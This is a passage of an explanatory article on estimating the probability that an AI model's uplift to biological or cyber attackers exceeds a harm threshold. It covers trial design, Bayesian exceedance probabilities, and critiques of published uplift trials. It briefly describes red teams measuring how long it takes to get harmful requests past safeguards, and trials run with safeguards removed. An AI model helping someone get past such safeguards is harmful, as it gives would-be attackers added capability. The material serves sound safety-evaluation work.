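# Estimating the probability that an AI model's uplift exceeds a harm threshold from evaluation trials

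## What is being estimated when an AI model is said to give dangerous uplift?

In AI safety research, uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with other available tools, such as a search engine, a textbook or ordinary software. Developers and governments worry most about uplift on tasks that lead towards mass harm, such as making a biological weapon. Researchers measure uplift with an uplift trial. They give one group the model (the treatment arm) and another group only the other tools, usually the internet (the control arm), then set both groups the same task and count who succeeds. The task is normally a safe stand-in, or proxy, because asking volunteers to attempt the real one would be unethical.

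A developer needs a harm threshold to decide whether to release a model. The threshold is the smallest uplift that makes the added danger unacceptable without further safeguards. Trials are small and people vary a lot, so the developer can't determine the true uplift exactly from the counts, but can use them to estimate the probability that it exceeds the threshold. This estimate requires some statistics and many judgement calls, starting with what "uplift" means in a given trial.

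*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper proposing standards for such trials, lists conflicting uses of "uplift". RAND, a US research organisation, applies the word to any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for gains between model versions, with no human in the comparison. The paper prefers "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes that the effect is positive. The objection is fair, since a model can also mislead people or waste their time. But the word is now common, and it does little harm as long as estimates of uplift can be zero or negative.

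### Why a harmful output is not yet uplift

In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to get harmful output from a model. Success shows that the model can produce such output, but not that the output makes anyone more capable, since the same information may be in a library book and somebody still has to act on it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize these exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and the reports for rarely including a baseline of what motivated people could do with a web search.

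A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that the model tackles alone, with no users involved. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but a high-scoring model may give no uplift if users cannot follow its answers or would have found them anyway. Users may also get some uplift from a model with a mediocre score if they can fill the gaps themselves.

Only a trial with a control group directly compares what people can do with and without the model. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the standard design, in which one group has the model, the other has only web search, and the gap between their results indicates the marginal risk. Random assignment makes that gap interpretable because it keeps skill and enthusiasm from differing systematically between the groups.

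A trial can still miss a rare user who gets far more out of the model than the rest, because trials usually report an average over participants, while a red team looks for the worst case. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition in which the model does the task alone, to check whether participants contributed anything or just relayed its output.

### What a trial has to fix

A report that a model "doubled success" is incomplete unless it specifies whose success, at what task, and compared with what. A trial's estimand is the exact quantity it is designed to estimate. The US drug regulator's guidance, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2021), tells researchers to define the estimand before they design the trial. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists its five components: population, treatments, endpoint, summary measure and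 intercurrent events. Intercurrent events, such as a patient taking an extra drug, happen after treatment starts and change what the measurements mean.

What an uplift trial estimates depends on a handful of choices, each of which can change the answer. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Much of what they describe as methodological difficulty is really doubt about the estimand, the quantity a study is meant to estimate.

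Researchers cannot recruit terrorists for a trial, so they recruit students or professionals whose motives and constraints differ. The result also depends on participants' experience with AI, so a trial of today's users estimates only today's uplift. One expert expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, and possibly a good deal in the same person after six months of learning. Another complained that people conflate how well users do with a model today with how well they would do a few years after its launch, once they have become much better at using AI.

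The baseline tools need to be specified with the same care, because uplift over a search engine is a different quantity from uplift over last year's chatbot. Some control arms get basic internet search, while others get human experts or alternative software. The realistic baseline also changes as free AI tools improve.

The uplift measured on a given outcome depends on how long participants are allowed. Suppose that 2% of the control arm and 8% of the treatment arm have finished after one day, and 60% and 75% have finished after a month. The model has quadrupled the success rate if the trial ends after a day, but raised it by a quarter if the trial ends after a month. One of the experts told Paskov and colleagues that it is often unclear from published model documentation whether participants had a day or a week. The outcome also covers only the route to harm that the researchers chose to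 test, so finding no uplift on that route does not rule it out on others.

A trial also estimates different things depending on whether the model's safeguards, such as refusals and filters, are on. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes tests of maximal capability, which evaluators generally run before safeguards are added, from tests of the protected system. A trial without safeguards estimates how much the model could help someone who had stolen it or bypassed its protections, while a trial with them estimates how much the product helps a user who has to deal with refusals.

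Cheating shows why intercurrent events belong on the list. Suppose the true success rate is 20% without the model and 40% with it, and one in five people in the control arm secretly use it. The control arm's rate rises to 24%, and the ratio between the arms falls from 2 to about 1.7. Both ratios are valid, but 1.7 is the effect of being assigned the model when some of the control arm cheats, while 2 is the effect if nobody in the control arm had access. The second is usually the better target for judging what the model adds to the world, but researchers have to choose it in advance and then find a way to estimate it.

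### One gap, three numbers

In a hypothetical trial, 100 science students without specialist training attempt a proxy task. Researchers randomly assign 50 of them to a model with its safeguards off, and the other 50 have the internet without AI tools. Each student has eight hours. Ten students succeed without the model (20%) and 20 succeed with it (40%).

The risk difference is 40% minus 20%, or 20 percentage points. "Risk" here means the success rate; the term comes from medicine, where the outcome is often a disease. The risk ratio is 40% divided by 20%, which is 2. The odds ratio divides the odds of success with the model (20 successes to 30 failures, or 0.667) by the odds without it (10 to 40, or 0.25), which gives about 2.7. People sometimes misread an odds ratio as a risk ratio, which here would make a doubling of the success rate look closer to a tripling.

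Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure of uplift, partly because it has no units and so allows comparison between tasks. It is easy to grasp, and a doubling of success is a natural example of a harm threshold. But the same ratio can describe very different situations:

| Success without model | Success with model | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
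|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 2.02 | 10 |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 2.67 | 200 |
| 45% | 90% | 2 | 11 | 450 |

At a base rate of 60%, even a model that guaranteed everyone's success would fall short of a threshold of 2. Ratios of scores are less reliable still, because they also depend on how the scale is numbered. If markers grade plans from 1 to 5, a rise from 2 to 4 is a doubling, but if the same grades are numbered 0 to 4, the identical improvement is a rise from 1 to 3, which is a tripling. A ratio therefore needs to be reported with its base rate and calculated on a scale with a true zero.

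When the base rate is zero, Vaccaro and colleagues let the ratio go to infinity and treat it as a flag that the model has created a new capability. That makes sense if the true rate is zero, but a control arm with no successes doesn't show that it is. If the true success rate were nearly 6%, a control arm of 50 would produce no successes about one time in twenty. A single success in the group using the model would then count as infinite uplift, even though the true ratio is finite.

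Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the ratio. On the ordinary scale, a doubling sits 1 above "no effect" and a halving only 0.5 below it, although they are mirror images. Their natural logs are +0.69 and −0.69. The log of an estimated ratio also tends to scatter more symmetrically around the truth, so the familiar recipe of "estimate plus or minus about two standard errors" works better on it. (The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance.) For *a* successes among *n* people with the model and *c* among *m* without it, the standard error of the log ratio is approximately

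√(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*c* − 1/*m*)

In the invented trial, the standard error of the log ratio is √(1/20 − 1/50 + 1/10 − 1/50), or 0.33. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the log ratio and converting back gives a range for the ratio of 1.04 to 3.83.

### The statistical vocabulary

That range is a 95% confidence interval. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true ratio. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 1.04 and 3.83. Ji (2026) is careful to make this distinction in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*.

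The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if a null hypothesis, usually that the model makes no difference, were true. For the invented trial, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.049. This test keeps the total of 30 successes fixed and calculates how often chance would split them at least this unevenly between the arms. By convention, researchers call a result below 0.05 statistically significant, so this one is just under the threshold. A common approximate test gives 0.03.

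Bayesian statistics assigns probabilities to the uplift itself. It needs a prior, the probability distribution for the uplift before the trial data come in. A simple choice is to treat every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely in each arm. This seemingly neutral prior implies a one-in-four chance that the model more than doubles the success rate.

It also needs a likelihood model, which is a rule for how probable the observed data are under each possible uplift. The obvious rule is that people succeed independently of each other and that everyone in an arm has the same chance of success. Under that rule, the probability of 20 successes among 50 people is about 11% if the true success rate is 40%, and under 1% if it is 25%.

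Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance, describes the posterior as the updated, post-study information. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. For the invented trial it runs from about 1.06 to 3.8, almost the same as the confidence interval. Unlike the confidence interval, it means that, given the prior and the model, the ratio has a 95% chance of lying inside it.

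### The probability that matters

A release decision needs one number from that posterior, the exceedance probability:

P(uplift above threshold | data, assumptions)

In the invented trial, the posterior probability that uplift exceeds the threshold is about 46% if the threshold is a doubling, about 79% if it is 1.5 and about 10% if it is 3. Drug regulators already work with this kind of quantity. Ji writes the criterion for a successful trial as Pr(*d* > *a* | data) ≥ *c*, where the vertical bar means "given", *d* is the treatment effect, *a* is the smallest effect worth having and *c* is the certainty required. A developer testing for dangerous uplift hopes that this probability is low, unlike a drug company, which hopes that it is high.

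It is easy to mistake two other findings for it: "the effect is significant" and "the best estimate is above the threshold". Some more invented trials, with the same flat prior and a threshold of 2, show how far apart they can be:

| Successes with model | Successes without model | Best estimate of ratio | p-value | Probability that ratio exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 of 2,000 | 400 of 2,000 | 1.2 | 0.003 | under 0.1% |
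| 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 2 | 0.049 | 46% |
| 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 | 0.58 | 54% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 3 | under 0.001 | over 99.9% |

The trial with 2,000 people per arm is clearly significant but all but rules out a doubling. The trial with ten per arm is nowhere near significant, yet a doubling is slightly more likely than not. This happens because a significance test of this kind tests for zero effect, not for an effect above the harm threshold. The best estimate is no better a substitute for the probability of exceeding the threshold, because it doesn't show how much data it is based on. It is 3 in both of the last two trials, comfortably above the threshold, but the probability of exceeding the threshold is close to 50% in one, while in the other exceeding it is nearly certain.

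The probability also depends on the "assumptions" after the bar. With ten people per arm, a good part of that 54% comes from the flat prior, and a sceptic who started from a different prior would get a different number from the same data. The probability applies only to the estimand, which is the uplift for these participants on this proxy task, in eight hours, with safeguards off. Estimating what a malicious group could do with the released product takes further assumptions, which the trial did not test.

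## How is a harm threshold turned into a number a trial can be compared with?

Developers state their harm thresholds in words. In the system card (technical report) released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It gave an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background.

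*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording that three companies had in force by July 2026. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 keeps the phrase about basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets its "High" level at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covers uplift to actors with low to medium resources that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

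It is hard to compare a trial result with words like these. They don't settle, for example, whether a model that raises success by a factor of 1.7 gives significant help. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic concedes in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". The company's 2026 policy doesn't specify in advance which test results would count as crossing the threshold, so Anthropic decides this separately in each system card.

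The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's Opus 4 card used those available in 2023. A control arm with access to today's internet matches neither baseline.

### From tolerated harm to a multiple

DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" suggests a way to get a number. Anterola and colleagues use a standard decomposition:

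expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups attempt a certain kind of attack each year without help from AI. Each has a 0.1% chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people. Expected harm is 100 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. This is a long-run average, and in about nine years out of ten nobody dies.

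Now suppose that a model multiplies the chance of success by *R* and changes nothing else. Expected harm becomes *R* × 1,000, so the model adds (*R* − 1) × 1,000 deaths a year. If the most that a regulator will tolerate is 1,000 extra expected deaths, the largest acceptable *R* is 2. In general:

harm threshold = 1 + (tolerated added harm ÷ baseline harm)

Setting the threshold at a doubling therefore means accepting as much new harm as already exists. Whether that is reasonable depends on the baseline. If 1,000 extra deaths a year are tolerable, the threshold is 11 times the baseline when the baseline is 100 deaths a year, and 1.1 times when it is 10,000.

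The rarer the harm is without AI, the more uplift the formula permits, because a tiny risk multiplied by ten is still small. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the baseline rate, which nobody knows for biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues put the modern rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero, and partly for that reason they decline to give a numerical threshold for such attacks.

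A model might also tempt more people to try. If it multiplies attempts by *A* as well as success by *R*, expected harm rises by a factor of *A* × *R*, and the threshold for *R* has to come down:

harm threshold = (1 + tolerated added harm ÷ baseline harm) ÷ *A*

With the same figures, a 50% rise in attempts lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.33. If attempts double, the extra attempts use up the whole tolerated addition, so the threshold allows no improvement in anyone's chances of success. An uplift trial gives no information about *A*, because researchers recruit the participants and tell them to try.

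Dividing by *A* assumes that newcomers are as likely to succeed as the people who would have tried anyway, but they may well be less likely to. Suppose the model raises the success rate of the original 100 groups from 0.1% to 0.15% and draws in 50 more. If the newcomers also succeed 0.15% of the time, expected harm rises to 2,250 deaths, which is over the limit of 2,000. If they succeed only 0.05% of the time, expected harm rises to 1,750, which is under the limit. A trial of the original groups would give a ratio of 1.5 in both cases.

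If the trial covers only part of the route to harm, converting the threshold takes a further step. Anterola and colleagues split a biological attack into six stages and multiply the chances of getting through each one, given success at all the stages before it. Small gains therefore compound. A model that raises success by a fifth at each of four stages raises overall success by a factor of 1.2⁴, or 2.07. It would exceed a threshold of 2, even though a trial of any one of those stages would show a factor of only 1.2.

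They also argue that large gains at the stages that depend on information may matter little while the physical stages remain hard. That is true of the absolute chance of success, which stays low, but not necessarily of the ratio, because doubling the chance of passing one stage doubles the overall chance, however small the chances at the other stages are. The argument does hold for the ratio if people who could plan only with the model's help do worse in the laboratory than people who could have planned alone. That seems likely, but it is an assumption that a planning trial can't check.

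### The multiples that Anthropic used

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published both a trial result and the multiples it compared the result with. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The others also had Claude, with its extended reasoning and research features but without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

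| Group | Average score | Reported multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift multiple of 2.8 or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, while a multiple of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. An earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a multiple of 1.53 under the updated rubric. Opus 4 was also within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it close enough to the limit that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and released it with stronger safeguards.

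Under the formula, if attempts and damage are unchanged, a threshold of 2.8 means tolerating added harm of 1.8 times the baseline, and a threshold of 5 means tolerating four times the baseline. Anthropic doesn't give the baseline or the tolerated harm alongside these figures, so an outsider can't check them.

A more basic problem is that the trial could not have reached either mark for significant added risk, even if every participant with Claude had written a perfect plan. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a control average of 25% caps the multiple at 4, which is below the upper figure. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the scores, it could not exceed 0.75. The lower figure was within reach, since it required an average score of 70%.

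The result is also imprecise. Anthropic doesn't say whether its ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard deviations and each arm had nine people, an approximate 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's multiple is about 1.75 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, it is roughly 0.8 to 7.5. The value 2.8 is well inside both intervals.

The formula needs a ratio of success probabilities, but the trial results are ratios of rubric scores. Anthropic notes that all participants had critical failures, so if success means a plan without one, nobody succeeded in any group and the ratio is undefined. The company says it is unsure how uplift on an evaluation translates into the real world, and its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. It describes text-based trials as much weaker proxies for real scenarios, which also involve hands-on skill, materials and persistence,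 and says it kept a similar threshold for them in order to be conservative.

Later cards use different evaluations. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, an addendum for an updated version of Opus 4, covers the same threshold with additional automated evaluations. For other models, Anthropic has run trials that score experts on the protocols they write. Anterola and colleagues cite multiples of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5 in those trials, against a threshold of 2 fixed in advance. Reviewers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic published these multiples without confidence intervals, so the rise toward 2 and the later dip could both be noise. Opus 4's two multiples, 2.53 and 1.82, come from different tasks with different thresholds, so they aren't interchangeable.

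### Attackers who give up and attackers who don't

The formula uses one chance of success for every attempt. Real attackers vary in how long they persist, and a model may help the persistent ones more or less than the others. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build this into what they call an uplift model. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level.)

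Specialists in the threat estimate the number of attempts a year (*a*), the damage per success (*D*), the distribution of time that attackers invest, and the chance of success without AI after any given time. They use the results of capability evaluations to estimate the same success curve for people who have the model without safeguards. The annualised risk is then

*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

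where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t* and *f*(*t*) is the probability density of the time invested. The integral is just the average chance of success over all attackers, weighted by how many persist for how long. Clymer and colleagues calculate the risk with and without the model and call the difference uplift, so in their usage it is an amount of expected harm per year. (Their printed formula for the world without AI contains the success curve for the unprotected model, which looks like a slip.)

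Safeguards enter as lost time. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past them, and the developer shifts the success curve later by that amount. Suppose evading the safeguards doubles the time a project takes. An attacker who has three months then gets as far as an unhindered user would in six weeks. Here is an invented example, with 100 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success as before:

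| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.12% |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Average | | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.132% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 1,000 | 3,500 | 1,320 |

If the limit is 1,000 additional deaths, the unprotected model far exceeds it, at 2,500, and the protected model stays under it, at 320. The unprotected model multiplies overall success by 3.5, but no trial with a single deadline would measure that ratio. A three-month trial would measure a ratio of 5, and a year-long trial about 2.4. To compare a trial with a threshold that covers all attackers, the developer must know how long attackers persist and guess the ratio at the durations it didn't test.

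With this approach, the threshold can stay in deaths or dollars, and nobody has to agree on a multiple. A trial informs one curve in the risk model. But Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attack requires. They accept that some of their assumptions are false and argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, for example by entering a high number of attempts. They also call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

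### A threshold in dollars

Anterola and colleagues work through the expected-harm calculation for cyberattacks, using $1 billion of added harm a year as their reference point. They take the figure from California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, laws that define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The match is loose because California's figure is for a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. They offer their figure only as an order of magnitude.

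They use another team's estimate of what cybercrime costs the world as the baseline, about $500 billion a year with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add to each. For phishing, they start from 80 million attempts a year and a loss of $10,000 per success. The model would add 20% more attempts, 12% of which would succeed, causing an extra $19.2 billion in harm. Across all ten kinds, the extra harm would be $67.9 billion if anyone could use the model through a public interface.

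That method counts only the new attempts. In the phishing example, the old success rate was 10%. If existing criminals also improved to 12%, the extra harm would be $35.2 billion, nearly twice the method's estimate.

The total scales directly with the assumed baseline:

| Who can use the model | Added harm if baseline is $100bn | $500bn | $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model's weights to download | $27.2bn | $135.8bn | $271.6bn |
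| Anyone, through a public interface | $13.6bn | $67.9bn | $135.8bn |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06bn | $0.32bn | $0.63bn |

A tenfold change in the baseline doesn't change any verdict in the table. Public access is over $1 billion in every column, and vetted access is always under $1 billion. The vetted row is less reliable, though, because it depends on guesses about how well identity checks and monitoring keep criminals out. Anterola and colleagues present it as a target for auditors to test.

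Tolerating $1 billion of added harm on top of a $500 billion baseline gives a harm threshold of 1.002 times the baseline. Over the range of baselines, the threshold runs from 1.01 down to 1.001. If 20% of people succeed at some task without a model, a trial would need about 16 million people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise by a factor of 1.002, to 20.04%. For a harm this common, the derivation produces a threshold that no trial can test, and the developer has to rely on the harm model. For very rare harms, it produces a large threshold that nobody can determine precisely, so trials are most useful for harms between these two extremes.

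### Asking experts for the missing probabilities

Even with good tests, the chance of success in the real world is hard to establish. For break-ins to large company networks, Anterola and colleagues use a 60% success rate because Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs in a simulated network. When they multiply stage-by-stage probabilities for the same kind of attack, they get 8.4%, and they do not resolve the sevenfold difference.

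Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting probability judgements from specialists, is the usual way to fill such gaps. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot by the risk research group SaferAI, looked at one step of an attack on a large corporation, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware. The researchers told the experts that the group succeeds 25% of the time without a language model, a figure that came from professional forecasters. They then showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest task in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its model could reliably solve. Each expert wrote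 down an estimate, discussed it with the others and then revised it.

The estimates were 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. Divided by the 25% baseline, these give ratios of 1.2 to 1.4 and 1.6 to 2.6, respectively. The second range spans a threshold of 2, and it is the one that matters now because Anterola and colleagues put frontier models at about 93% on Cybench. Seven experts answered every question and disagreed widely, and Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The estimates are judgements about what a benchmark score implies, and nobody has checked them against real attacks.

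SaferAI then tried the approach on whole attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model has four inputs: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. Nine experts gave estimates with ranges for one kind of attack, ransomware against a small company, and language models prompted to act as experts produced estimates at larger scale. The team drew random values from each expert's ranges, multiplied them together, and pooled the results into a distribution of total harm.

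The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities of success, partly because a probability can't go above 1. An uplift trial can measure the input on which the experts already agreed most, so it doesn't resolve their larger disagreements about the others. All four inputs contributed to the added risk across the nine models, so a threshold for success alone leaves out part of the harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

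### When the threshold is shakier than the trial

One objection is that the threshold is too uncertain to justify carefully computing the probability that uplift exceeds it. A trial with 2,000 people per arm can estimate a risk ratio to within about 12% either way, but the estimate of baseline harm used to set the threshold may be wrong by a factor of three, so a threshold of 2 could as easily have been 1.3 or 4.

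The exceedance probability, P(uplift above threshold | data, assumptions), can include uncertainty about the baseline as well as about uplift, because the threshold need not be a fixed number. The analyst draws a value for uplift from the posterior and a baseline from its own distribution, works out the threshold that this baseline implies, and records whether uplift exceeds it. After many thousands of repetitions, the share of draws in which uplift exceeds the threshold is the exceedance probability.

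Suppose the tolerated addition is still 1,000 deaths a year, but the baseline is uncertain, with a median of 1,000 and a 90% chance of being between 316 and 3,160. (The shape is lognormal, so the logarithm of the baseline follows a bell curve.) The threshold then has a median of 2 and a 90% range from about 1.3 to 4.2. Applied to three of the earlier invented trials, with the same flat prior:

| Successes with model | Successes without model | Probability that uplift exceeds exactly 2 | Probability that uplift exceeds the uncertain threshold |
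|---|---|---|---|
| 480 of 2,000 | 400 of 2,000 | under 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 46% | 45% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | over 99.9% | 83% |

The probability from the small trial hardly changes, because that trial's estimate was already uncertain and near the middle of the threshold's range. The probabilities from the large trials become much less certain. Even if a trial of unlimited size established that the ratio was exactly 3, the probability of exceeding the threshold would be only 84%, and only learning more about the baseline could raise it. A developer who reports 99.9% in that situation is treating the threshold as known.

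The two draws should not always be independent. If the control arm does unexpectedly well, unaided attackers may be more capable than previously thought. That would raise the baseline and lower the threshold, so the same result would affect both sides of the comparison.

Anterola and colleagues sketch a related rule for biological risk, which could be applied once someone has collected the expert estimates it needs. It would trigger action if the 90th percentile of the ratio of success probabilities across simulated scenarios exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 2. This is equivalent to acting when the probability of exceeding the threshold reaches 10%. The rule accounts for uncertainty about uplift but keeps the threshold fixed, so it would need the extra draw to account for uncertainty about the baseline too.

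A probability distribution makes less sense for the tolerated harm than for the baseline, because the tolerated harm is a choice and not an uncertain fact. Averaging several people's choices gives a number that none of them would endorse, so showing the result for each choice is more informative. With the baseline fixed at 1,000 deaths a year, the thresholds of 1.5, 2 and 3 applied earlier to the trial with 50 people per arm correspond to tolerating 500, 1,000 and 2,000 extra deaths a year.

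## What does a significance test say about uplift, and what does it leave out?

In the early uplift trials, researchers tested whether the gap between the arms was significantly different from zero. They had no agreed harm threshold and did not report the probability of exceeding one. The two best-known trials, one by RAND and one by OpenAI, came out in January 2024, and neither found a significant effect. Both used models from 2023, so their findings are out of date. Anterola and colleagues now describe uplift at the ideation stage of a biological attack as large and near the ceiling, while uplift over the whole route remains low and uncertain. But researchers still use the same tests, and the argument over OpenAI's trial showed most of the ways they can go wrong.

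### Twelve teams and a difference of −0.22

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, describes the RAND exercise. Teams of three researchers, called cells, played malicious groups and wrote attack plans over seven weeks, with each person working up to 80 hours. In each of four fictional scenarios, one cell had only the internet and two cells also had a language model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B" (RAND doesn't name them). The main comparison covers these 12 cells, eight with a model and four without. It excludes three extra cells, one of which was made up of experienced model users.

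Experts scored each plan for biological and operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND's viability score is the geometric mean of the two, the square root of their product, so a low score on either pulls the result down more than it would in an ordinary average. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2 instead of 3. The internet-only cells averaged 3.52 and the cells with a model 3.30, a difference of −0.22 with a p-value of 0.64.

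A confidence interval is more informative than a significance test, and one can be calculated from RAND's figures. The report gives a t-value of −0.49, which is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error is about 0.45 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference gives an interval from −1.1 to +0.7. That interval is too narrow for so few cells, and the small-sample version is about −1.2 to +0.8.

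So the exercise did not rule out that the model improves plans by 0.7 or 0.8 points. It is hard to say whether that would matter without a harm threshold on this scale, but it isn't a trivial difference, given that the four internet-only cells ranged only from 2.99 to 4.32.

The average also combines results from two models. Cells with LLM A scored 0.12 points above the internet-only cells, while cells with LLM B scored 0.56 points below them. With four cells per group, the interval for LLM A alone runs from about −1.8 to +2.0. This much wider interval is more relevant to a release decision, because a developer decides whether to release a particular model.

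Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. Both figures look optimistic. A gap of 1.0 is roughly the smallest *observed* difference that would have been significant. If a model truly added 1.0 point, the observed gap would be too small to be significant about half the time. The true gain would have to be about 1.4 points for an 80% chance of detection. An observed gap of 0.22 would need about 16 times as many cells to reach significance, because precision grows with the square root of the sample size.

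They write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a bolder conclusion from RAND, that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". He thinks this may overstate the result because the exercise covered only planning. The bolder wording also presents a failure to detect a difference as a finding that there is none.

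### A hundred people and fifty tests

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of GPT-4, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet, which made four groups of 25. The experts given GPT-4 had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version.

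Each participant did five written tasks, one for each stage from ideation to release. Graders who didn't know which participants had the model scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how hard they found each task. Mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Mean completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students.

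OpenAI ran 50 one-sided t-tests, which check only for a difference in the expected direction, one for each combination of five metrics, five tasks and two groups. None was significant after correcting for the number of tests. In a footnote, OpenAI says the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and so made no correction. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both.

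OpenAI also tried to judge whether the gain mattered in practice. It treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a mark for concern and counted how many people reached it on each task. It compared the groups using Barnard's exact test, which suits differences between two proportions in small samples. More people reached the mark with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again no difference was significant. The mark is a compromise, since OpenAI writes that strictly only a 10 indicates success, but very few participants scored 9 or 10 on any task except ideation.

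The 8 out of 10 is a threshold for one person's score. A harm threshold for a model would be some increase in the number of people who reach 8. OpenAI didn't set one, and it tested against an increase of zero.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift". This is a claim about the upper limit of the uplift, which a test against zero doesn't provide. We can roughly estimate that limit from the footnote. If the footnote refers to the experts, and their gain of 0.88 was significant in a one-sided test at 5%, the standard error was no more than about 0.52 points. The top of the 95% interval could then be as high as 1.9 points out of 10. Some people might still call that mild, but OpenAI would need to justify calling a gain of that size mild.

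### Was the correction right?

When a model makes no difference, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. Fifty such tests on that model will produce two or three false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%.

The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms across multiple tests by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 ÷ 50, or 0.001. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%, however the tests are related. When they are strongly related, as scores for accuracy and completeness on the same answer surely are, the correction is stricter than necessary.

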